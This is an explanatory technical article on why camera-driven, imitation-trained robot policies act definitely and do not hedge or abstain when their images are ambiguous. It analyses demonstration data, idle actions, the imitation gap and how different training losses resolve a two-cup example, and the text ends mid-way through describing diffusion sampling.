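# Why camera-driven robot policies act confidently instead of hedging or abstaining

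## What a robot policy outputs, and what hedging or abstaining would mean

A robot policy is a neural network that maps camera images, and often a written instruction, to robot motions. Most current policies for robot arms learn by imitation. People operate the arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the operator's actions, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces those actions. Such policies can fold shirts and spread sauce on pizza dough. They also tend to keep producing definite motions when the image is blurred, blocked or ambiguous, whereas a person would slow down, look again or ask.

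In a simple example, a robot arm faces a table with two cups, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right, and is instructed to grasp a specific one. A smear on the camera lens leaves both cups visible but makes them impossible to tell apart, so each is equally likely to be the correct one. Such smears are common. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) lists lens contaminants, along with dead pixels and electronic noise, among the faults that damage the image before any network processes it.

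### One control cycle

Each cycle begins with images from the cameras and readings from sensors in the arm, which give its joint positions or the position of its hand. An encoder, the part of the network that processes images, turns each image into a list of numbers. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate encoder for each camera and joins the resulting lists into one. The rest of the network then computes an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted all at once. A lower-level controller converts these actions into motor commands that move the arm. After the arm has executed part or all of the chunk, the cameras deliver new images and the cycle repeats.

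How long the arm runs on old images depends on the settings. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested two vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies built on a network that has already learned from images and text. One was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and the other GR00T, from NVIDIA. Their simulated arm executed 20 actions a second. π0.5 predicted ten actions at a time, of which the arm executed five; GR00T predicted forty, of which the arm executed eight. So for a quarter of a second with π0.5, and 0.4 seconds with GR00T, nothing new in the images could affect the motion. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight actions per prediction worked best on most of their tasks, since longer stretches slowed the arm's reactions. Nearly every large policy-training effort now uses chunks, according to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026),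 in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*

Robot policies are usually trained by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on demonstrations. In the simplest case, as Lazzati and colleagues describe it, training splits the recordings into pairs of an observation and the action the demonstrator took next, and adjusts the network to predict the action from the observation. If the policy outputs chunks, the network learns to predict the next several actions instead. The pairs don't record why the demonstrator acted or how sure he was.

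Policies differ in how they turn the encoded image into an action. A regression policy outputs one action per observation, and training minimises its distance from the demonstrated action, so the same input always yields the same motion. A generative policy refines random noise into an action in steps, so two runs on the same input can yield different motions. With the two cups, a regression policy may aim at the empty space between them (mode averaging), while a generative policy can sample a motion toward one or the other. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) uses one policy of each type, with OpenVLA-OFT as the regression policy and π0.5 as the generative one. In an older design, the network picks each number in the action from a fixed list, much as a language model picks the next word. OpenVLA, the predecessor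 of OpenVLA-OFT, works this way, with 256 possible values for each number.

### An output with no entry for doubt

The network outputs a table of fixed size. In *SURE* (2026), which builds on OpenVLA, the table has one row for each future action in the chunk and one column for each number in an action. For π0.5 in the tests by Suh and colleagues, it has ten rows of seven numbers: three for the hand's displacement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The network fills all seventy cells whatever the images contain, and no value in any cell means that the right action is unclear.

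Some policies output an eighth number. In the models in *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a project that trained policies on data from many robots, it can end the episode. One of these models, the early VLA described in *RT-2* (2023), is meant to use this command to signal successful completion, not to abstain. RT-2's underlying vision-language model can write sentences, and it can still do so when answering ordinary questions about pictures. During a robot task, however, the software restricts its output to valid action codes, so it cannot produce a sentence such as "the lens is dirty".

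A policy can keep the arm still by outputting zeros if its outputs are velocities or displacements, or by repeating the arm's current position if they are positions. But these are ordinary motion commands, and demonstrations already use them for purposes other than abstaining. In one task of Chi and colleagues, the arm dips a ladle into thick tomato sauce and has to stay motionless while the ladle fills, so near-zero motion at that point is part of the task. Recordings also contain idle actions, steps with almost no movement, because the operator paused. Holding still also takes a complete command, including a gripper setting. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses zero displacement with the gripper open as the hold action in its experiments, which is sensible before a grasp but would make an arm drop a full cup it was already holding.

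In practice, the policies Jang and colleagues tested seldom stood still. They gave six VLA checkpoints (saved versions of trained policies) an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, and all six moved the arm in every one of 200 episodes. Two of the checkpoints also received impossible requests, such as "eat the cream cheese". Both again moved every time, and in 61% and 73% of episodes they completed some task that nobody had asked for. The camera images in these tests were good, so the results don't show what the policies do when the images are poor.

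Suh and colleagues replaced one camera's image with a black frame, or froze it at an old image, from the start of an episode. With the scene camera black, π0.5's success on one group of tasks fell from 95.3% to 23.3%, while the average size of its movement commands fell only by about a quarter, from 0.76 to 0.58 in the policy's own units. GR00T behaved similarly. The smaller movements could reflect caution, but an arm that had lost its way and was moving slowly would produce the same average. Either way, nothing in the output indicated that a camera had failed.

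Carrying on is sometimes the right response, though. Chi and colleagues waved a hand in front of their policy's front camera for three seconds, or thirty commands at ten a second, while the arm was pushing a T-shaped block. The arm jittered a little but stayed on course and pushed the block into place. This was a single demonstration, but it shows that a rule of stopping at every bad image would interrupt some tasks the policy could have finished.

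### Three meanings of "confident"

People who call such a robot confident may mean any of three things. The first is decisive motion, where the arm moves briskly and steadily to one place. The second is a narrow action distribution in the network's output, where repeated samples for the same input, or the probabilities over OpenVLA's 256 values, cluster around one action. An onlooker can't see this by watching the robot. The third is a high reported probability of success, such as a 90% chance that the action will work. A policy needs a further output to report this probability, because the table of motions doesn't include one.

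A policy can move decisively even when its distribution over actions is wide. In the block-pushing task, the arm can go around the T-shaped block from either side. Chi and colleagues found that their policy approached from the left and right about equally often but kept to one side within each attempt, so someone watching a single attempt wouldn't see the alternative. The wide distribution didn't indicate a problem here, because both routes work. With the two cups, an equally wide distribution would mean an even chance of grasping the wrong one.

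Nor does a narrow distribution imply a good chance of success. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, measured the entropy of OpenVLA's output, a number that is low when the probability sits on a few values and high when it is spread over many. Failed attempts could show low entropy for most of their length, with brief spikes near the start of the failure. Successful attempts could contain high-entropy stretches, which Tang and colleagues put down to harmless noise and small adjustments. This is less odd than it sounds. Behaviour cloning trains the probabilities to match what the demonstrator would do next, and that is a different quantity from the probability that the cup ends up in the gripper. (Whether a reported probability of success agrees with the observed rate is a further matter, called calibration.)

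The second meaning hardly applies to regression policies. They output a single action, so repeated runs on the same input show no spread, whether the image is clean or smeared. This lack of spread comes from the policy's design and is not evidence of confidence about the scene. A distribution can also be narrow without any visible decisiveness, as when all the probability lies on keeping the ladle still.

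A robot policy can move decisively and still fail, most plainly when a camera freezes. When Suh and colleagues tested π0.5 with a frozen scene camera, its movement commands were almost normal in size (0.71, compared with 0.76 normally), but its success rate was 2.7%. At least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 85.3% of the frozen-camera episodes.

### Hedging, abstaining and two kinds of uncertainty

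A policy hedges when it chooses an action that keeps several possibilities open. Faced with the two cups, the arm could slow down, or lift its wrist camera for a view that avoids the smear. Sometimes the arm can learn more by touching an object. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a small push can reveal how an object responds to force, while a reach may block the camera's view of it. Hedging is easy to confuse with mode averaging because the first part of the motion can be the same. An arm that moves to the midpoint between the cups is hedging if it waits there for a better image, but if it closes its gripper there, it has averaged two good actions into a bad one.

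A robot abstains when it stops, refuses or asks for help instead of performing the task motion. A policy's usual output has no option for this, so several groups add one outside the policy. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) puts a classifier around a VLA to choose among those three responses, and reserves abstention for tasks entirely outside the training data. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the policy proposes several candidate actions and a separate vision-language model selects one of them or "none of the above". The paper also distinguishes ambiguous requests, which the robot can clear up by asking the user, from cases where the policy cannot do the task and needs more training. It argues that a robot should not always stop when it detects either problem.

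A model that can express a refusal may still fail to refuse. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) examined cases in which GPT-5.4, a language model that can output any text, should have abstained from planning a robot task but did not. In 134 of these cases it assumed unverified facts about objects, and another 124 were classified as overconfident action. These counts cover only failures, so they don't show how often the model fails to abstain. They are still evidence against the idea that a wider range of outputs would by itself solve the problem.

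What a robot should do about its uncertainty depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that more training data would not remove; epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. Lee and Har use the standard way of dividing the total spread, or variance, of an action *a* for an input *x*:

$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid x,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

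θ stands for the network's weights and ranges over all settings that are plausible given the training data. The aleatoric term is the average spread of actions within one network, and the epistemic term is how much the average actions differ between networks.

In the cup example, let *a* be the sideways position the arm reaches to, either −10 cm or +10 cm. If every plausible network goes left half the time and right half the time, each gives *a* a mean of zero and a variance of 100 cm². The networks agree, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. If instead half of the plausible networks always go left and the other half always go right, the total variance is still 100 cm², but it is entirely epistemic. An engineer with only one network, which always goes left, could sample it a thousand times and see no spread, even though the training data didn't determine which way to go. For this reason,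 Lee and Har hold that repeated sampling from one generative policy mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty.

The smear can cause both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty about which cup is which is aleatoric, because a thousand more demonstrations filmed through the same smear would not make the cups easier to tell apart. A second look or wiping the lens would still remove this uncertainty, which is why hedging makes sense. If the training images contained no smears, there is also epistemic uncertainty, because the data don't determine how the network responds to one.

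A policy cannot ask a question because its output table has no entry for doubt. It could still hedge, because slowing down and lifting the wrist camera are ordinary motions that fit in the table. Three explanations address why policies don't hedge: the demonstrations show almost nothing but people proceeding with the task, the training objective favours one definite motion, and neural networks respond to unfamiliar images with familiar motions. Researchers still dispute whether trained generative policies really retain several possible motions, and whether a policy's own output can be used to predict when it is about to fail. They also disagree about whether conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a threshold with a stated long-run error rate, can determine when a robot should ask for help, and about whether engineers should train abstention into the policy, add it around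 the policy, or avoid it.

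## The case that demonstrations teach robots only to act

The first explanation for why robot policies don't hedge is that their demonstrations rarely show hedging. Behaviour cloning trains a network only on responses that demonstrators gave. Demonstrators know which object they want and can usually see it, so they seldom stop in doubt, lift the wrist camera for a second look or ask which cup to take. Developers also often discard failed attempts. On this view, a policy keeps acting when its lens is smeared because its recordings contain little except people carrying on.

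Some demonstrations are easier still. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced the policy of that name, reports tests at a sink modeled on one in BridgeData V2, a collection of robot-arm demonstrations. In every original recording at that sink, the gripper started directly above the target object, so the operators never had to reach across or search for it. Later processing can narrow the data further. The system in *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) generates demonstrations by program, keeps the successful ones, and then discards those on which the existing policy has an unusually high training loss. The loss is high when a motion differs from what the policy would already do, so the system could well discard a recording of an arm backing away for a better view.

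A cloned policy can do more than replay its data. Chi and colleagues moved the T-shaped block after their policy had finished pushing it and was moving the arm to its end position. The arm turned back and corrected the block, which no demonstrator had done. OpenVLA scored 7.5 out of 10 at lifting an eggplant from starting positions that required a sideways reach, although operators had demonstrated such reaches only in other settings. In both cases the policy recombined familiar behaviors, such as pushing and reaching. Ordinary recordings contain only one behavior that a policy could use to stop out of doubt, which is the stretches when the arm doesn't move.

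### Why recorded pauses don't teach caution

Idle actions are common when people operate robots remotely, according to Chi and colleagues, and waiting for a ladle to fill is only one cause. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) observed subtle pauses in successful recordings just before difficult manoeuvres, such as a delicate grasp. In *Practice Makes Policies* (2026), where a robot collects its own training data, the arm stands still while a vision-language model determines the next step. Other idle actions are artefacts, such as the all-zero actions at the start of demonstrations in BridgeData V2.

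Demonstrations come closest to showing doubt when an operator pauses before a delicate grasp or while lining up a plug, perhaps unsure exactly where the socket is. But the recording then shows the operator inserting the plug, so a policy can copy only a short pause followed by the attempt, when the camera image is clear.

Outputs that end a task, such as RT-2's success signal, don't indicate doubt either. In Chi and colleagues' sauce tasks, the policy ends the task by lifting the ladle or spoon. *Practice Makes Policies* treats a motion as converged when no joint changes by 0.02 or more between steps for eight steps in a row. A policy that stood still because it was unsure would also meet this criterion.

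Before training, many developers delete the pauses from their demonstrations. *Practice Makes Policies* drops every frame after which no joint moves by at least 0.001, which removes the periods when the robot was waiting for the vision-language model. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It keeps a new frame only once the gripper has moved more than 0.3 cm, turned more than 0.1 radians (about six degrees), or opened or closed by more than 5% of its range. An operator who creeps towards a cup therefore leaves nearly the same frames as one who reaches for it briskly, about one every 0.3 cm, so the policy can't learn from either when to slow down. *Actions as Language* (2025) merges small recorded actions into larger ones. Without this step, its policy often output negligible movements even when the motion plan it had written looked sensible.

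### What happens when the pauses stay in

Developers have a practical reason for this filtering. OpenVLA tended to freeze when its training data included the all-zero first actions, and dropping the first step of each demonstration mostly fixed this. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes a similar problem when OpenVLA was trained further on trajectories from a motion planner, a program that computes paths for the arm. The trajectories included idle actions, and the policy often got stuck. Discarding the smallest movements, about a third of all actions, largely solved the problem.

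Chi and colleagues kept the pauses in the data for their real block-pushing task because the task required them. One of the older policies they tested for comparison, a recurrent network called LSTM-GMM, got stuck near the block in 8 of 20 attempts. They attribute this partly to the pauses and partly to the policy's difficulty switching stages of the task at the right time. In a sauce-pouring task, LSTM-GMM filled the ladle but failed to lift it in 15 of 20 attempts. They suspect that its memory was too short to distinguish the dipping phase from the lifting phase.

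A policy trained on demonstrations can turn a brief pause into a permanent one. Suppose an operator waits two seconds before a grasp while the computer records ten actions a second. The recording then contains 21 nearly identical images, 20 paired with "stay" and one with "move". A policy that sees only the current image and outputs the most common action will stay. Because the image then doesn't change, the policy keeps outputting "stay" and the arm never moves again. A policy that samples actions in the recorded proportions moves with probability 1/21 at each step, so it waits about two seconds on average, as the operator did.

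Action chunks also help, because a chunk that begins near the end of a pause includes the movement that follows the pause. Chi and colleagues give this as a reason their policy copes with idle actions. The policy completed the block-pushing task in 95% of attempts with the pauses still in its training data.

### Getting an idle robot moving again

Chen and colleagues studied idling in its own right. They count a robot as idling when its joint positions *q* change by less than a threshold ε from each step to the next, for more than *T* steps:

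$$\lVert q_{t+1}-q_t\rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

Policies were trained on nine simulated two-armed tasks, such as putting fruit in a bowl or a glass on a rack. Of the main policy's failed attempts, 84.9% contained idling, typically just before or during a difficult step such as the grasp. On a real robot, where a three-fingered hand had to insert a connector into a socket, the figure was 90%.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the robot idles because its policy switches between several actions. They measured the variance of the actions their simulated policy sampled, which was 0.00038 in idle states and about six times as high, 0.0023, elsewhere. The idling policy was repeating the same small action. It was therefore more confident when stuck than when moving, in the sense that its action distribution was narrower.

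Their remedy is to detect idling and briefly override the policy. In simulation the override sends the arms part of the way back towards their starting position *q*₀:

$$a_\delta = \sigma\, q_t + (1-\sigma)\, q_0$$

With the chosen setting of σ = 0.6, the commanded position lies 40% of the way back. On the real robot, the override raises the arm 5 cm over half a second, and then the policy resumes.

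Success in simulation rose by 4.4 percentage points on average, and by almost 10 points on the fruit task. On the real robot, full insertions rose by 15 to 35 points depending on the connector. With 20 trials per method, that is three to seven more successes, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Deleting small actions from the training data and executing longer chunks worked less well. This reduced the share of failures that involved idling to 3.5%, but it often lowered overall success, perhaps because precise work also requires small actions.

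Chen and colleagues treat hesitation as a defect, and even trained a policy to be less likely to repeat actions that had led to idling in failed attempts. Their gains suggest that waiting was usually pointless on these tasks, though they also propose using idling to decide where a person should step in or record more demonstrations. Their override has something in common with hedging, because the three-fingered hand carries two cameras at its base and raising it also gives the policy a new view of the connector. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to escaping a state that traps the policy, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new position from that of the new view.

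One result from Chen and colleagues is evidence that the demonstrations don't explain everything. The connector policy idled even though its training data contained no pauses. The demonstrations came from a simulated policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). They suggest that the real robot idled because reality differed from the simulation, or because the policy couldn't tell similar states apart.

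### What the demonstrator could see

Even if every pause were kept, the demonstrations would contain no examples of searching if the demonstrators never needed to search. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns fruit picking from people. A person reaches for a fruit that looks ripe and leaves it on the branch if it feels hard. A robot without a sense of touch ought to turn a doubtful fruit to inspect it from all sides, but no picker demonstrates this. The imitation gap is the loss that arises when a demonstrator can perceive something the learner can't.

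Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) illustrate this problem in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* with a task they call 1D-Lighthouse. An agent starts in the middle of a row of cells numbered from −*N* to *N*, and the goal is at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. The learner sees only the cells within a distance *i*. Its best plan is to pick a direction, walk until the end comes into view and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the expert never turns back, so its demonstrations don't show this plan. The expert goes left in half the examples and right in the other half, and the learner can't see why. The learner therefore learns to step left or right with probability 0.5 each until one end comes into view.

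Weihs and colleagues prove that this holds generally:

$$\pi^{\text{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\pi^{\text{teach}}(S) \mid f(S)=o\big]$$

*S* is the full situation, *f*(*S*) is the part the learner observes, and μ describes how often each situation occurs in training. The right-hand side is the teacher's action distribution, averaged over all the situations that look like *o* to the learner. The best possible imitator outputs this average. In the two-cup case, suppose the operator stands beside the table and can tell the cups apart, while the policy receives only the smeared image. He always reaches for the correct cup, and his demonstrations average to a 50% chance of reaching left and a 50% chance of reaching right. Lifting the wrist camera has probability zero because he never needed to.

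Imitating the expert can take much longer than searching properly. When *N* = 10, the expert needs 10 steps. A learner that sees one cell in each direction and searches properly needs 19 on average: nine to bring one end into view and an average of ten more to reach the goal. An imitator with the same view wanders at random until it is one cell from an end, which takes 9² = 81 steps on average, so it needs an average of 91 in all.

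An imitator can also look far more decisive than this if it remembers its own moves and trains only on the expert's walks. In those walks, a first step to the left always leads to a goal on the left, so after one random step, the averaged action is to continue in the same direction with certainty. Half the time the imitator goes to the wrong end, where it has no example of turning back.

Weihs and colleagues also ran a two-dimensional version of the task, training 25 students for each combination of teacher and student vision. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did. If the teacher saw even slightly further, the students' performance dropped sharply, although the widest gaps didn't consistently produce the worst results.

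Vuorio and colleagues use a task with higher stakes. One of two doors hides gold, worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger, which carries a 100-point penalty. Listening at the doors loses one point and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so he never listens. An imitator picks a door at random and scores −45γ on average, where γ, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. An agent that listens first scores 10γ − 1.

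Instead of copying actions, their method infers from the demonstrations what the expert was trying to achieve and combines this with a prior, an assumption made in advance about how much to reward or penalize gathering information. It then computes the best behaviour for an agent that doesn't know where the tiger is. The demonstrations can't supply the prior, because the expert never gathers information. The agent listens forever if the prior makes listening as attractive as finding the gold, and guesses as the imitator does if the prior penalizes listening too heavily. The method also worked in a small maze with images as input, but Vuorio and colleagues supplied in advance where exploring was possible and the correct rule for updating beliefs, neither of which a robot in a kitchen would have.

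Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, tested directly whether missing information causes cloning to fail. They trained teachers by reinforcement learning in simulation, then cloned them into students that observed less and, for comparison, into students that had the same information as the teacher. The table gives success rates for three navigation tasks, all of which the original teachers solved perfectly. For CollectHealth, the figure is the share of boxes collected, or zero if the agent hit a wall.

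| Task | What only the teacher observes | Cloned student | Cloned student with the teacher's information | Student trained by reinforcement learning on its own observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | Which of four corners is the goal | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TunnelVision | Obstacles beside and behind the agent | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CollectHealth | The positions of all remaining boxes | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

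Of the three, TunnelVision is the closest to a robot that ought to look again. The student sees only ahead and has to turn to see what is beside it, while the teacher sees in all directions and can reach the goal without turning. In Corners, the cloned student did about as well as picking one corner at random.

The CollectHealth comparison is weaker evidence than the other two because the better-informed students received exact coordinates instead of camera images, and coordinates are easier to learn from. But in a fourth task, which used a simulated running robot, the students received images both times. With half of each image missing, the cloned student scored −268 and its teacher scored 2187. With whole images, the student scored 2113.

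These results support the view that the demonstrations cause the problem. In Corners and TunnelVision, students that trained on the same limited observations but learned from a reward succeeded every time, so the limited view didn't prevent them from learning to search. Mammadov and colleagues' method restricts the teacher to a representation that contains only what the student could also observe. In Corners, a separate network that tried to read the goal from this representation was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A teacher with this restriction also has to search, and the student can then run the same policy on its own observations. Students of these teachers had success rates of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98 on the three tasks. These experiments used simulations and artificial teachers, so the size of the gap for human operators and real cameras is still unknown.

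### Would examples of stopping be enough?

If missing examples are the cause, adding demonstrations of stopping should help when the robot's images show the reason for stopping. By the averaging formula, a policy learns to stop as often as demonstrators stopped in situations that look the same to it. Suppose an operator drives the arm using only the robot's camera images and stops whenever smear keeps him from telling the cups apart. The policy then learns to stop for smeared images and continue for clear ones. If he watches the table directly, he may stop for reasons the images don't show, such as a person approaching from behind the camera.

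Suppose a demonstrator calls for help in 2% of the situations that look ordinary to the policy, and the policy chooses twice a second whether to continue or call for help. If it copies that rate, it will call for help after 25 seconds on average, even when the image is clear. Demonstrations that include refusals would likewise teach it to refuse sometimes in ordinary situations.

Recovery examples have a similar limitation. DAgger, a standard method for collecting them, lets the student act and records the action the teacher would take in each state the student reaches. In the experiments of Mammadov and colleagues, this raised the student's success from 0.28 to 0.84 in CollectHealth, but only from 0.24 to 0.38 in Corners and from 0.12 to 0.15 in TunnelVision. The teacher could still see what the student couldn't, so the actions it recommended didn't need to include looking around.

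Letting operators sense only what the policy will sense, the obvious remedy, can make the demonstrations impossible to record. Chi and colleagues had an expert use two robot arms to operate an egg beater. The expert failed all ten attempts without force feedback in the controls and succeeded in all ten with it. The policy receives camera images and the actual and commanded positions of the arms and grippers, which reveal those forces only indirectly.

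Even storing an example of stopping takes care. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for policies with memory, warns that a row of zeros doesn't mean "hold position" in its data, because the gripper number is an absolute setting and zero opens the fingers part-way. To hold position, the policy has to output the current gripper width instead. A developer who added examples of stopping as rows of zeros would teach the robot to loosen its grip whenever it was unsure.

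A finer filter could at least preserve pauses that have a visible reason. *CrafterDojo* (2025) tried this with a video game agent whose training recordings were half idle actions. Its filter removed idle stretches of fewer than 20 steps and all idle actions during sleep, but kept longer waits, such as standing beside a stone that blocks a skeleton's arrows. The agent's score rose from 95.48 without the filter to 97.68 with it. *CrafterDojo* doesn't compare this with removing every idle action, so the gain may come entirely from the pauses the filter deleted.

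Better demonstrations would also have to cover many kinds of bad image, since a policy that has learned to stop for a smear won't necessarily stop for a black frame. Without examples of stopping, the demonstrations don't fully determine what a policy does. For the two cups behind the smear, they contain as many reaches to the left as to the right. Whether the arm goes to one cup, heads for the space between them or wavers depends on how the training objective scores each option.

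## The case that the training objective forces one definite motion

Networks trained on the same demonstrations can produce different motions if their training objectives score actions differently. A training objective, or loss, is a formula that assigns a penalty by comparing the network's output with the demonstrated action. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. The second explanation for definite motion is that the usual losses are lowest when the network outputs a complete task motion, however ambiguous the image, unless the demonstrators waited.

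Suppose the recordings contain 100 reaches that began with the same smeared image of the two cups. The operators could tell the cups apart. They reached for the cup on the right, at +10 cm, 70 times and for the cup on the left, at −10 cm, 30 times.

### What each loss returns for one ambiguous image

With squared error, a policy that outputs the sideways position *a* has an average penalty of

$$L(a) = 0.7\,(a-10)^2 + 0.3\,(a+10)^2$$

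The slope of this curve is 2*a* − 8, which is zero at *a* = 4. The lowest possible penalty is therefore 84, for reaching 4 cm right of centre, where there is no cup. Reaching for the right cup scores 120 and reaching for the left cup 280. The same thing happens with any distribution of demonstrated actions *A* for an image *o*, because the average penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-A)^2 \mid o\big] = \big(a-\mathbb{E}[A\mid o]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(A\mid o)$$

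Only the first part depends on the output, and it is zero when the output equals the mean. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) divides the remaining variance into scatter within each mode and distance between modes. If the operators' reaches scatter around each cup with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the scatter contributes 1 cm² and the distance between the cups contributes 84 cm². More training can't reduce either figure. The 84 cm² measures how ambiguous the image was, but a regression policy's output doesn't include it, only the mean.

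Absolute error penalises the distance itself instead of its square. Between the cups, the average penalty is

$$0.7\,(10-a) + 0.3\,(a+10) = 10 - 0.4a$$

The penalty falls steadily up to the right cup, where it reaches 6, and rises beyond it. In general the minimum is at the median, the value with half of the demonstrated actions on either side. A majority of 51% is enough to put the median at the right cup. With exactly even odds, the penalty is 10 everywhere between the cups, so the loss doesn't determine where the arm goes.

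OpenVLA-OFT is trained to minimise absolute error. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025), which introduced the policy, cautions that this loss may struggle when the demonstrations contain several valid actions. One reason is that the loss treats each number in the action separately. For example, three equally likely cups might sit 10 cm to the left, 10 cm to the right, and straight ahead but 10 cm further away. Absolute error is smallest at the median sideways position, which is the centre, and the median forward position, which is the nearer row, so the arm reaches between the first two cups, where there is nothing.

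For each number in an action, the original OpenVLA assigns a probability to each of 256 possible values, called bins. Its loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the demonstrated bin. In the example, the average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to the right cup and 0.3 to the left. Assigning 0.9 to the right cup raises the loss to 0.76. Cross-entropy therefore penalises overconfidence on training images, and the definite motion comes from the next step, when the software picks one bin. It can take the most probable bin every time or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

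Drawing each number separately can also produce a mixture of two actions. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, call this "uncoordinated" behaviour. If the right cup also stood further away than the left one, independent draws would combine one cup's sideways position with the other's distance 42% of the time. OpenVLA avoids this by predicting each number given the ones before it.

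A policy can instead output a bell curve, or Gaussian. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) points out that fitting a single Gaussian of fixed width amounts to minimising squared error. If the network also predicts the width, the best fit for the two cups peaks at 4 cm with a standard deviation of 9.2 cm, and only about a fifth of draws from it land within 2 cm of either cup. A mixture of two Gaussians can place one on each cup, and *Behavior Transformers* uses such mixtures. A well-fitted generative policy has the same effect without a fixed number of curves, because each output is a random draw from the distribution of demonstrated actions.

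The last column of the table assumes that the right-hand cup is correct in 70% of new cases, as it was in the demonstrations.

| Training objective | Where the arm reaches | Chance of grasping the correct cup |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 cm right of centre | 0% |
| Absolute error | The right cup every time | 70% |
| Cross-entropy, most probable bin | The right cup every time | 70% |
| Cross-entropy, Gaussian mixture or generative model, sampled | The right cup in 70% of draws, the left in 30% | 58% |

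Sampling does worse than always going right because it picks the less likely cup 30% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). None of the policies abstains, because each loss measures only how closely the output matches what an operator did, and no operator stopped. An objective that penalised a wrong grasp more than a request for help could favour asking, but these losses include neither penalty.

### An average is still a definite motion

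Aiming four centimetres right of centre is a compromise only in sideways position, because the averaging applies to each number in the action chunk separately. In all 100 recordings the arm moved forward by the same distance and closed the gripper at the same moment, so averaging leaves those numbers unchanged. Only the sideways numbers differ. The arm therefore reaches forward at its normal speed and closes its gripper firmly on the bare table. To hedge, it would have to delay the forward motion or the grasp, and neither varies across the demonstrations.

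*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) tested this on four simulated navigation tasks with obstacles and between 2 and 16 valid routes. Each policy took one image as input and predicted the whole 60-step path at once. After training on 1,000 demonstrations per task, the regression policy never succeeded on any task, because it predicted an average of the routes.

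They then tried a surgical robot that had to grasp a piece of artificial bowel on one side or the other of a sensitive spot, while avoiding the spot itself. The training data contained 45 demonstrations for each side. The regression policy averaged the two and failed in all 20 trials, since the average of the two safe grasps lies at the sensitive spot. The policies received the instrument's position instead of camera images, so poor vision can't explain the failure. Another policy collapsed to grasping on only one side during training, but it still succeeded in 85% of trials because either side was safe.

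Averaging can also occur in a partly generative system. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) examines robots that first generate a possible future and then use a second network to infer the action that leads to it. In a toy version, the valid actions lie near +1 and −1. If training pairs generated futures with recorded actions independently, a future in which the robot goes left is often paired with a recorded action to the right. A second network trained with squared error then outputs zero. Making the generated futures more realistic doesn't help, because the mismatch comes from the pairing.

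The same arithmetic applies to demonstrations of stopping. Suppose operators hold the arm still in 60% of recordings with a certain smeared image and move it towards the right cup by 1 cm per step in the other 40%. A policy trained with squared error moves the arm towards the cup at 0.4 cm per step, while one trained with absolute error holds it still. A generative policy holds still in 60% of its draws, but because the image doesn't change while the arm waits, it keeps drawing from the same distribution. The chance that it is still waiting after four draws is 0.6⁴, or 13%. Adding the same demonstrations could therefore make a policy stop, slow down or only delay its guess, depending on the training objective.

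### How a diffusion policy arrives at one cup

To train a diffusion policy, Chi and colleagues take a demonstrated action chunk, add noise of a randomly chosen strength, and train the network to predict that noise. Training minimizes the squared error of the prediction, so the network still learns an average. The policy avoids the gap between the cups because the network's input now includes the noisy action as well as the image.

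For the two cups, let *x* be the noisy sideways position and σ the standard deviation of the noise, both in centimetres. The average demonstrated action, given the smeared image and *x*, is

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid x,\sigma] = 10\tanh\!\left(\frac{10x}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)$$

Predicting the noise amounts to predicting this average, since the noise is the difference between *x* and the action. When the noise is very strong, *x* carries almost no information and the average is 4 cm, the same as for squared-error regression. When the noise is weak, *x* shows which cup the action belongs to. With σ = 5, the average is 9.8 cm if *x* = 5 and −9.2 cm if *x* = −5.

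When the robot runs, the policy starts from noise and works back to an action:

1. The encoder processes the current images once.
2. The program fills the whole action chunk with random numbers from a Gaussian distribution.
3. The network receives the encoded images, the noisy chunk and the step number, and predicts the noise in the chunk.
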